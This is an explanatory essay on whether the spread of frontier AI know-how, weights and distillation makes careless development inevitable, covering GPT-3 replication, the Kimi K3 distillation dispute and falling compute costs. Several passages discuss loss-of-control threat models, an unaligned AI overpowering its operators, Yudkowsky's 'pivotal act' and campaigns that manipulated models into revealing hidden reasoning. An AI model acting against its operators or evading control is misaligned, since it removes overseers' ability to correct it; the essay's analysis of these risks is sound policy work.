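# Does the spread of advanced AI make it implausible that all developers will act responsibly? The cat-out-of-the-bag argument

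## What does the cat-out-of-the-bag argument claim, and what must be true for it to work?

Proponents of the cat-out-of-the-bag argument reason that once many people know how to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI), some will build it without proper precautions, so caution by the leading companies will not be enough to prevent a disaster. The name comes from the English idiom for a secret that nobody can take back. Other writers speak of a genie out of its bottle, or of proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control.

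People draw conclusions of different strength from the cat-out-of-the-bag argument. The mildest is that not every developer will act responsibly. A stronger one is that a few careless developers will cause a catastrophe however well the others behave. Some go further and conclude that restraint is pointless, so a careful company may as well go ahead. The stronger conclusions depend on further assumptions, so a reader can accept the first and reject the others.

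### How a frontier model comes to exist

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Familiar examples include the newest models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer is an organisation or person that trains a model or substantially retrains an existing one. Training a frontier model from scratch requires know-how, data and compute. Know-how includes published research, as well as unpublished methods and skills that people take with them when they change employers. The data are mostly text, in enormous quantities. Compute is computing power, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

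Training starts from a network of weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The weights are more or less random at first. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly. The developer repeats this on thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), for weeks or months. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with that file and the hardware to run it has the model. A further, shorter round of training turns the raw predictor into a useful assistant. Around this stage, developers usually add safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring, to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. The developer then either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or makes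 the model open-weight by letting anyone download, run and modify the weights.

Nearly all the difficulty is in creating a model rather than running it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, estimated that creating the most advanced models of the day cost tens of millions of dollars and noted that running a finished model is vastly cheaper. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to create one.

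Responsible development means testing a model for dangerous capabilities, securing it, adding safeguards, and holding it back when these measures fall short. Anderljung and colleagues propose a minimum standard. The developer first assesses whether the model could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented force, or evade human control by deception. Outside experts also examine the model independently. Based on the results, the developer releases the model without restrictions, releases it with safeguards, or cancels the release. After release, the developer monitors the model and repeats the assessment when users find new ways to draw out its abilities, which happens regularly. For frontier models, the white paper adds stricter practices, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between generations. All of this takes time and money,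 and cancelling a release also means losing its revenue, which is one reason to doubt that every developer will do it.

### The four premises

With these terms the argument can take a form that exposes its joints:

1. Reproduction: once one developer has reached a capability, others can reproduce it, at a cost that falls over time.
2. Numbers: so the number of developers able to reach that capability grows.
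3. Carelessness: some of these developers will not take precautions, and nothing will make them.
4. Sufficiency: one careless developer, or a few, is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Conclusion: care on the part of the leading developers does not prevent a catastrophe.

In this argument, followers only have to reach whatever level of capability is dangerous, even if they never catch up with the frontier. A model that could help someone build a weapon can still do so after newer models have overtaken it.

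Anderljung and colleagues' "proliferation problem" covers much of the reproduction and numbers premises. It is the spread among different actors of models, or of the knowledge and tools needed to make them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware has the capability at once. If the developer sells access and keeps the weights, others still commonly match or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years, because many of the most capable models use simple techniques and freely available data. Thieves may also take the weights, even before the developer has released anything.

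The cases in the white paper give the argument mixed support. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then retrained LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Training one model on the outputs of another to acquire some of its abilities is called distillation. The retraining cost less than $600, but Meta had already paid to train LLaMA itself. The Stanford group later withdrew its model, Alpaca, over cost and safety, but the code and instructions for recreating it stayed online.

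Rebuilding without the original's weights or outputs took longer. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, and an outside group released the comparable OpenFold two years later, having trained it on much less data. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind seems to have had a stronger one, Gopher, by that December. DeepMind did not disclose Gopher for another year, so outsiders counting capable developers during that year would have missed one. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples are not necessarily typical and that some may be harmless or beneficial. The cases are good evidence that copying is quick once weights or outputs are in circulation, but weaker evidence that anyone can rebuild a frontier model from scratch, because DeepMind was already an established AI developer.

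The carelessness premise claims that some developers will be hurried, overconfident, reckless or hostile, and that nothing will make them behave. The first claim is easy to believe when there are many developers, but the second is a separate claim about enforcement, which depends on law and politics. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, held that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. He was speaking at a summit in Paris where the United States and the United Kingdom had declined to sign a statement on AI. Anderljung and colleagues worry in particular about "unregulable actors like criminals and adversary governments". Even so, they see proliferation as a reason to regulate models early, before their capabilities spread, and propose safety standards, registration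 of large projects and possibly licences.

### Why the sufficiency premise matters most

If the reproduction, numbers and carelessness premises are all true, some developers will be careless, but the premises don't establish how much damage they will do. Licences and police don't stop all drunk driving, for example. It causes a steady toll of deaths, but societies survive this and can reduce it, and each driver who sobers up makes the roads a little safer. If careless AI developers were like drunk drivers, care by the leading developers would matter a great deal, since they have most of the users and the most capable models.

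The sufficiency premise rules this comparison out. It is true only if a single failure can do damage on the scale of a whole civilisation and if everyone else, careful developers included, cannot contain it. Then the good conduct of nine developers does not offset the bad conduct of the tenth. (How the danger grows with the number of careless developers depends on how likely each one is to cause the disaster.)

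Writers worried about this before anyone had built a large language model. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, contrasted nuclear weapons, which for a time required rare materials and closely guarded information, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that the dangers of these newer technologies were within reach of individuals and small groups: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Manifest Technology, a website on technology and society, quotes his regret that scientists began meeting on arms control only "well after the nuclear genie was out of the bottle". Frontier AI sits somewhere between Joy's two cases, because training a frontier model takes knowledge but also thousands of chips, which have to be manufactured and bought.

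The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, gave the worry a more general form. He hypothesised that at some level of technology, civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, global governance is too weak to solve problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary widely enough that somebody will do almost anything. This is very close to the carelessness premise. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his threshold for devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. One of Bostrom's scenarios, "easy nukes", imagines that small groups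 could cause mass destruction with little effort.

Bostrom offers this as a hypothesis, and it leaves open whether AI is the kind of technology he has in mind. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), responding in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* before the journal version of Bostrom's paper appeared, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned of the harm in relying too much on governance. That is a fair objection to anyone who treats sufficiency as obvious. Accepting the premise wrongly would be very harmful, because Bostrom's own remedy is much stronger policing and global government.

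The idea reached a wide readership with *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book by Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind, with the journalist Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman calls the difficulty of keeping control over powerful technologies "the containment problem". In a passage that Rowe (2025) reprinted in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, he compares the bomb's inventors with Henry Ford, who had no power to prevent car crashes, just as they had none to prevent nuclear war. The comparison captures inventors' loss of control well, but it treats two very different scales of harm as alike, and the sufficiency premise is about the scale of harm. Reviewers made similar criticisms. The LessWrong review *Book review: The Coming Wave* describes Suleyman as mostly vague about what failure looks like, and Air University's review, *The Coming Wave*, says he overstates the threat from AI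 and synthetic biology.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that nobody can stop in time. According to the notes in *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, Hassabis thinks the two need different solutions. The premises that matter most to the argument also differ between them.

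In the misuse version, the person who does the harm need not be a developer. A terrorist needs only a copy of a capable model's weights, or access to a model whose safeguards he can defeat. This makes it easier to believe that dangerous AI will be reproduced, since copying a file counts, and a single careless release can arm thousands of people. It is also easier to believe that someone will use it irresponsibly, because some people clearly want to do harm. The argument then depends mainly on the balance between attack and defence. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) gives the argument in steps: some technologies may give small groups extreme destructive power without giving others the means of defence; some people would like to destroy humanity, or would risk doing so; and advanced AI may be such a technology, or may produce one. The list's main counter-argument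 is that this raises the chance of disaster, but not massively. A related argument on the list is that AI will let a handful of people complete projects that once needed many workers, so most people's refusal to help will no longer offer protection. AI Impacts objects that this identifies an effect without showing how strong it is. Both objections seem right as far as they go.

The loss-of-control version can involve a well-meaning developer who wrongly believes that its system is safe. But the sufficiency premise is much harder to satisfy than in the misuse version, because the system must be capable enough to overpower its operators, it must act against them, and the rest of the world must be unable to stop it. Such a system would presumably take a great deal of compute to train and run, so the numbers premise may also hold for fewer actors.

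Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gives the starkest form of the loss-of-control version in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. Point 4 begins by claiming that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He writes that two years after the leading actor gains the capability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it. Weaker and weaker actors follow, each with a smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors refrained together, that "just delays this time limit". Lifting it would require a severe halt to both hardware and software progress across the whole Earth.

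The two years are a lag, the time between a capability first appearing in any model and its appearing in the models of a stated group of followers. Yudkowsky does not derive that figure or the figure of five actors, and nobody can check them against a capability that no one has yet shown, so they are best read as his guess at the order of magnitude. Point 4 covers reproduction, numbers and the failure of restraint. In point 3 he argues for sufficiency, claiming that the first failure to align an AI (make it pursue what its makers intend) at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everyone, with no second attempt. In points 5 to 7 he concludes, unusually, that a careful leader must perform a "pivotal act" that stops everybody else, because building a weak, safe system achieves nothing when a rival will build a dangerous one months later. His deliberately exaggerated example is burning all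 the GPUs in the world, and he thinks no weak and safe system could manage such an act.

Yudkowsky also holds that nobody currently knows how to align such a system. If he is right, careful developers would be hardly safer than careless ones, because testing and filters would not save anyone. The only effective precaution would be not to build the system.

Critics who share many of Yudkowsky's worries disagree with different premises of his argument. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the personal views of eight researchers, and point 4 of his list was among the most controversial. Of the four comments they published on it, three were "unclear" and one was "mostly disagree". One researcher thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult but cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible, and possibly enough to end the most dangerous period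 or buy time. The team largely agreed, however, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. Their doubts about point 4 therefore concern the carelessness premise, specifically whether nothing can restrain the other developers.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) takes nearly the opposite view. He grants that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy problem, of a kind on which governments have often failed to cooperate, but he disputes that a single failure would overwhelm everyone. He expects other advanced systems to exist already by the time any AI could defeat humanity outright. Aligned ones could speed up safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that an unaligned system would need to grow explosively. He concedes that a sufficiently powerful unaligned system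 would leave humanity very little chance of keeping control, so his disagreement is about how far one rogue system could get ahead of the others. He admits that he states most of his objections without argument.

### From catastrophe to "restraint is pointless"

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that a careful developer gains nothing by holding back. That conclusion also requires at least three assumptions: that the developer's restraint would not delay the catastrophe, or that a delay would have no value; that its own model would add no danger; and that its example and secrecy would not affect anyone else.

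Yudkowsky's point 4 directly contradicts the first of these, because he says that joint restraint does delay the time limit. He also thinks that delay could be very valuable, since he writes elsewhere in the list that people with a hundred years and unlimited retries would work out how to align AI. In the comments under Yudkowsky's list on LessWrong, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected that point 4 answers only "a particular bad plan". That seems right, because point 4 is an argument against relying on a decision by the leaders to abstain and doing nothing else, and it leaves open what people might do with the extra time.

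The assumption that a leader's conduct has no effect on others is weak too, because much of what spreads comes from the leaders. Meta paid for the model that the Stanford group retrained, and OpenAI's model supplied the answers. Anderljung and colleagues compare developers to security researchers, who keep a newly found software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it, and suggest that developers may similarly need to withhold the weights of dangerous models. They add that nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands, is difficult because a developer may not discover that a model is dangerous until after its weights are public or someone else has stolen or reproduced it.

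## What does a second developer need in order to reproduce a frontier model?

A second developer needs less than the first did, and how much less depends on what they copy. A developer who reads a paper learns the method but still has to pay for training, while one who obtains the weights does not. The reproduction premise covers both cases, although far more people could manage the second.

| Route | What the follower gets | What the follower still lacks | Large training compute needed? |
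|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers and code | Methods, settings, software tools | Practical skill, the trained model | Yes |
| Staff who change employer | Unpublished methods, practical skill | Chips, data, weights | Yes |
| Independent rediscovery | Nothing from the leader | Everything, including the cost of failed experiments | Yes |
| Distillation | Some abilities, in the form of examples to train on | The weights and the broad base beneath those abilities | Yes for a new flagship, no for improving an existing model |
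| Theft of secrets | Designs and methods | Chips, the trained model | Yes |
| Theft of weights | The whole model | The know-how to build the next one | No |
| Downloading open weights | The whole model, legally | Often the training data and the full method | No |

### What GPT-3's imitators had to find for themselves

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is the fullest historical study of efforts to reproduce a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-3. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, mostly in 2022. It covers nine models, including GPT-3 itself. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", essentially a network that learned to predict text using at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The other two were clearly weaker. Cottier used public documents and conversations or emails with about 30 experts to estimate when each developer finished its model, what the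 compute cost and how many people worked on it.

Seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, which it had not yet disclosed. The first equally good model that outsiders could obtain, OPT-175B, took 23 months. Meta built it to replicate GPT-3 and announced it in May 2022. Its accuracy was about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks, which only just met Cottier's threshold for "equally good". Meta approved each applicant for access, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the weights. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

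The two lags differ because the followers lacked different things. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, the data and the chips. According to Rethink Priorities, they did not know how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as developers make them bigger. They learned this from the papers on GPT-3 and on these "scaling laws". Cottier thought that if OpenAI had not published the papers, another developer would have made the same discovery in about 6 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. It therefore seems that rivals, at least well-equipped ones, can rediscover such an insight on their own, but more slowly than by reading the paper. A developer can also help its rivals simply by showing that something works. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the imitators, ahead of donated compute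 and open-source training tools.

For everyone else the main obstacle was compute, followed by talent. Cottier estimated the total compute cost, including experiments and failed attempts, at $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B, a fall partly due to better chips. He estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries in an average project, with an interval of 3 to 81 times. More money could partly make up for less skill. With about $2 million for compute, a developer would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million it could afford mistakes, and roughly four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. He was 85 per cent confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, the only developers to publicly produce such a model were companies that did machine-learning research and had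 more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included such a company.

Published details saved followers less than one might expect. Cottier estimated that disclosing every training setting for a GPT-3-like model would save a replicator about 8 per cent of the compute cost. The lack of open-source training code delayed EleutherAI by perhaps two months and Meta by perhaps two weeks. But small savings add up, and he describes a "diffusion cascade" in which the spread of tools, datasets and smaller models makes a large model easier to build. He also thinks that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, and that both delays probably slowed imitators significantly.

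His numbers are rough, often uncertain by a factor of ten, and they come from a handful of models of one kind. He also left out leaks and espionage, because neither seemed to have mattered at that point.

### Less publishing, and people who move

Cottier was 70 per cent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. OpenAI soon did. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now also try to hide much of the reasoning that their models write out before answering.

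Moonshot, a Beijing company whose Kimi models are open-weight, says it publishes its core techniques and papers, according to udn's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. A new developer in 2026 can therefore learn a good deal from companies that have nearly caught up with the leaders, even when the leaders publish little.

As leading developers publish less, staff who change employer matter more, because they know which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong. For example, a group of OpenAI employees, several of whom had co-written the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released its first Claude models in 2023. The founders brought the skills with them, but the company still had to raise the money for chips. A few experienced people can make a well-funded newcomer competitive, but they can't do the same for every developer.

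### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese models

A follower can distil a stronger model without access to its weights by sending it a large number of questions or tasks and training its own model on the answers. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the follower's model can learn the method as well as the result.

Developers routinely use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters article based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project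 from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights can be downloaded. By combining distillation with a downloaded model, they avoided the most expensive stage of training. The same researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

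The American companies object to covert, industrial-scale distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

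The numbers Anthropic reported then grew. In June it wrote to two US senators about more than 28.8 million exchanges through accounts it linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was accusing seven laboratories based in China. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and said Alibaba had used the answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

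OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller campaign from July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that the company keeps hidden, without breaking into its databases or encryption. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the effort and counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, but did not say how many requests succeeded.

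Only the companies have the logs, so outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The companies making the accusations also compete with the developers they accuse. Anthropic supports US export controls on chips and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for those controls, since large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. However, Anthropic's own computers generate the answers, so a developer copying the model presumably needs its chips mainly for training on them.

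#### The case of Kimi K3

The US government joined the dispute on 22 July 2026, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that came close to the leading American models. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", a recently released model. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions a day earlier.

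Moonshot had already denied the rumours on 21 July, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its corporate business, told Chinese journalists that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. He credited three techniques that Moonshot had developed itself. One was an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, which he said halved the cost of reaching a given performance. The other two changed the network's structure. At a meeting in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing concrete, a US official told Reuters, as Khaleej Times reported.

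The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that text written by Claude went into K3's training, but it doesn't show how the text got there, because a great deal of Claude's writing is on the public internet.

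Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reported that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launches were so close together. Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reported that Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and attacked K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. His concession carries some weight because his employer is one of the accusers.

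Huang denied that K3 was a copy. The accusers say Moonshot collected answers from American models and trained on them. Both claims could be true, because Moonshot could have trained on those answers and still gotten most of K3's improvement from its own engineering.

#### How much does distillation add?

Nobody has publicly settled how much distillation helps developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps with tools) from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected,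 but it doesn't quantify the uplift. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, an article in the newsletter Transformer that favours stronger chip controls, concluded in July that the share of K3's advanced abilities due to distillation was unknown.

Distillation on the scale of these campaigns could hardly replace pretraining, the long first stage of training. Huang spoke of 20T of training data, presumably 20 trillion tokens. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to Moonshot contained 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, they would total 17 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of that amount. That much data could still matter a lot in post-training, the shorter second stage, where the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples worth using.

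Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects measures against distillation to slow certain Chinese labs' intermediate updates in the near term, because those updates depend on post-training. He says limits on remote access to compute would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

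Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November 2026 target for a flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the number of weights). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Another person said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too, and that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. If these accounts are right, distillation had been saving these developers time, and one company achieves little by blocking it alone.

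The anonymous sources describe delays but don't say how much of the delay the safeguards alone caused. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations did give an estimate for compute, saying that the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all access to chips overseas.

### Theft and open weights

Theft can transfer more than distillation can, depending on what the thief takes. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers while secretly affiliated with two technology companies in China. Files like these could help someone build a better computing cluster, but they do not contain a trained model,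 and the recipient still has to buy or make the chips.

In early 2023 a hacker also stole details of OpenAI's technology from staff discussions on its internal messaging system, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Neither case involved the weights of a frontier model, which would be the most valuable thing to steal because a thief who had them could skip training. The nearest public example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights.

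When a model's weights are open, a second developer can get the finished model without stealing it and retrain it cheaply for a new purpose. Usually the developer only has to work out how to run it, which was easy in 2022. Rethink Priorities estimated that running one copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model the size of GPT-3, for 24 hours cost about $240 and produced 150 million words. One excellent computer science graduate who had taken a relevant course could have set it up with three months of work.

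Newer models are harder to run. Huang said K3 is too large for customers to install privately. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent that much hardware, but most individuals could not keep it running for long. Still, running K3 takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it.

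### What is still scarce

The basic recipe for a language model is now widely available, as are the software tools, the knowledge that larger models work better, and capable open-weight models to start from. Ordinary training text was cheap in Cottier's study, where compute cost about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text, but better data are harder to get. Huang said that the world's usable training data are nearly exhausted, which may help explain why companies go to such lengths to collect answers from stronger models.

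Experienced people are scarcer, but they can change jobs, and a developer can make up for some lack of skill by spending more on compute.

Large-scale compute remains the scarcest ingredient. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that the Chinese company could give him only 16,000. He expected Huawei's shortage to last at least three years, according to Transformer. Liang had some reason to blame a supplier when talking to investors, but the gap is too large to dismiss as an excuse. DeepSeek is one of the best-known AI developers in China and has plenty of know-how, but it still lacked the hardware.

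For now, only organisations that can get very large numbers of advanced chips can train a frontier model from scratch. But any of them can publish the weights, and a thief could publish a stolen copy. After that, people can use the model without the chips needed to train it.

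## How fast does a given level of capability become cheaper to build?

Training compute is the largest barrier to building a frontier model, but the barrier to reaching any particular capability falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this in terms of compute efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. If a developer spends i dollars, the price of chips determines how many operations that buys, H(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce, so performance is p = A(H(i)). Cheaper chips or better algorithms therefore raise p for the same spending.

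Chips and algorithms have both improved quickly. Between 2006 and 2021, computing speed per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute in 2020. (Rethink Priorities' figure of $49 million also included experiments and failed attempts.) Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. In both cases, the figures imply that the cost fell roughly three- to fourfold a year.

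### The access effect and the performance effect

Rising compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, so the biggest spenders reach capabilities that nobody had before.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large investor is the first to train a model with some "Capability X". After further efficiency gains, the company can train one too, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large investor's newest model is far better than either of theirs.

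Leaders lose this advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better and others catch up. Without a ceiling, leaders can stay ahead, and they have also spent more on each new model. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, over 20 times the estimate for GPT-3. The gap between leaders and followers can therefore widen even as followers gain abilities that only leaders used to have.

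### What the rate means in dollars

If the cost of reaching a fixed level falls by a factor g every year, the cost after t years is:

cost(t) = cost(0) / g^t

The table applies this to a training run that costs $100 million today. The four rates span the main published estimates of algorithmic progress, and the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Yearly factor g | Cost after two years | Cost after four years | Years until the cost reaches $1 million |
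|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $11 million | $1.2 million | 4.2 |
| 6 | $2.8 million | $77,000 | 2.6 |
| 16 | $390,000 | $1,500 | 1.7 |
| 60 | $28,000 | $8 | 1.1 |

The cost of training the equivalent of a $100 million model will not fall to $8 in four years. A rate that high might hold for the first months after a breakthrough, but it can't last for four years. Errors in g also compound. If the true annual factor is 4 rather than 3, the cost after four years is about $390,000 rather than $1.2 million.

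Cheaper chips would make the cost fall faster. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, g is about 4.2, and the $100 million run costs about $5.6 million after two years. But the formula leaves out salaries, data and failed runs, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

The most commonly cited estimate is that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes any reductions from post-training.

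*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability fell about sixfold each year. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy to separate the best models, so the researchers combined 38 of them to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 on average by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed C therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

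Small differences in k change the estimated yearly factor a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Meta's Llama 2 models give k = 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while its Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues (2025) could not explain the discrepancy. Their overall range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, differs slightly from the others because it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks and fits a trend to the models that used the least compute at each level. The median trend was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted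 average was nearly 60-fold. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's answers.

The trends for individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew this after the author reran the analysis without them and got 16- and 44-fold. The author expected about 20-fold overall, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The two largely agreed in the end. The critic forecast that the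 compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, and the author thought that quite likely.

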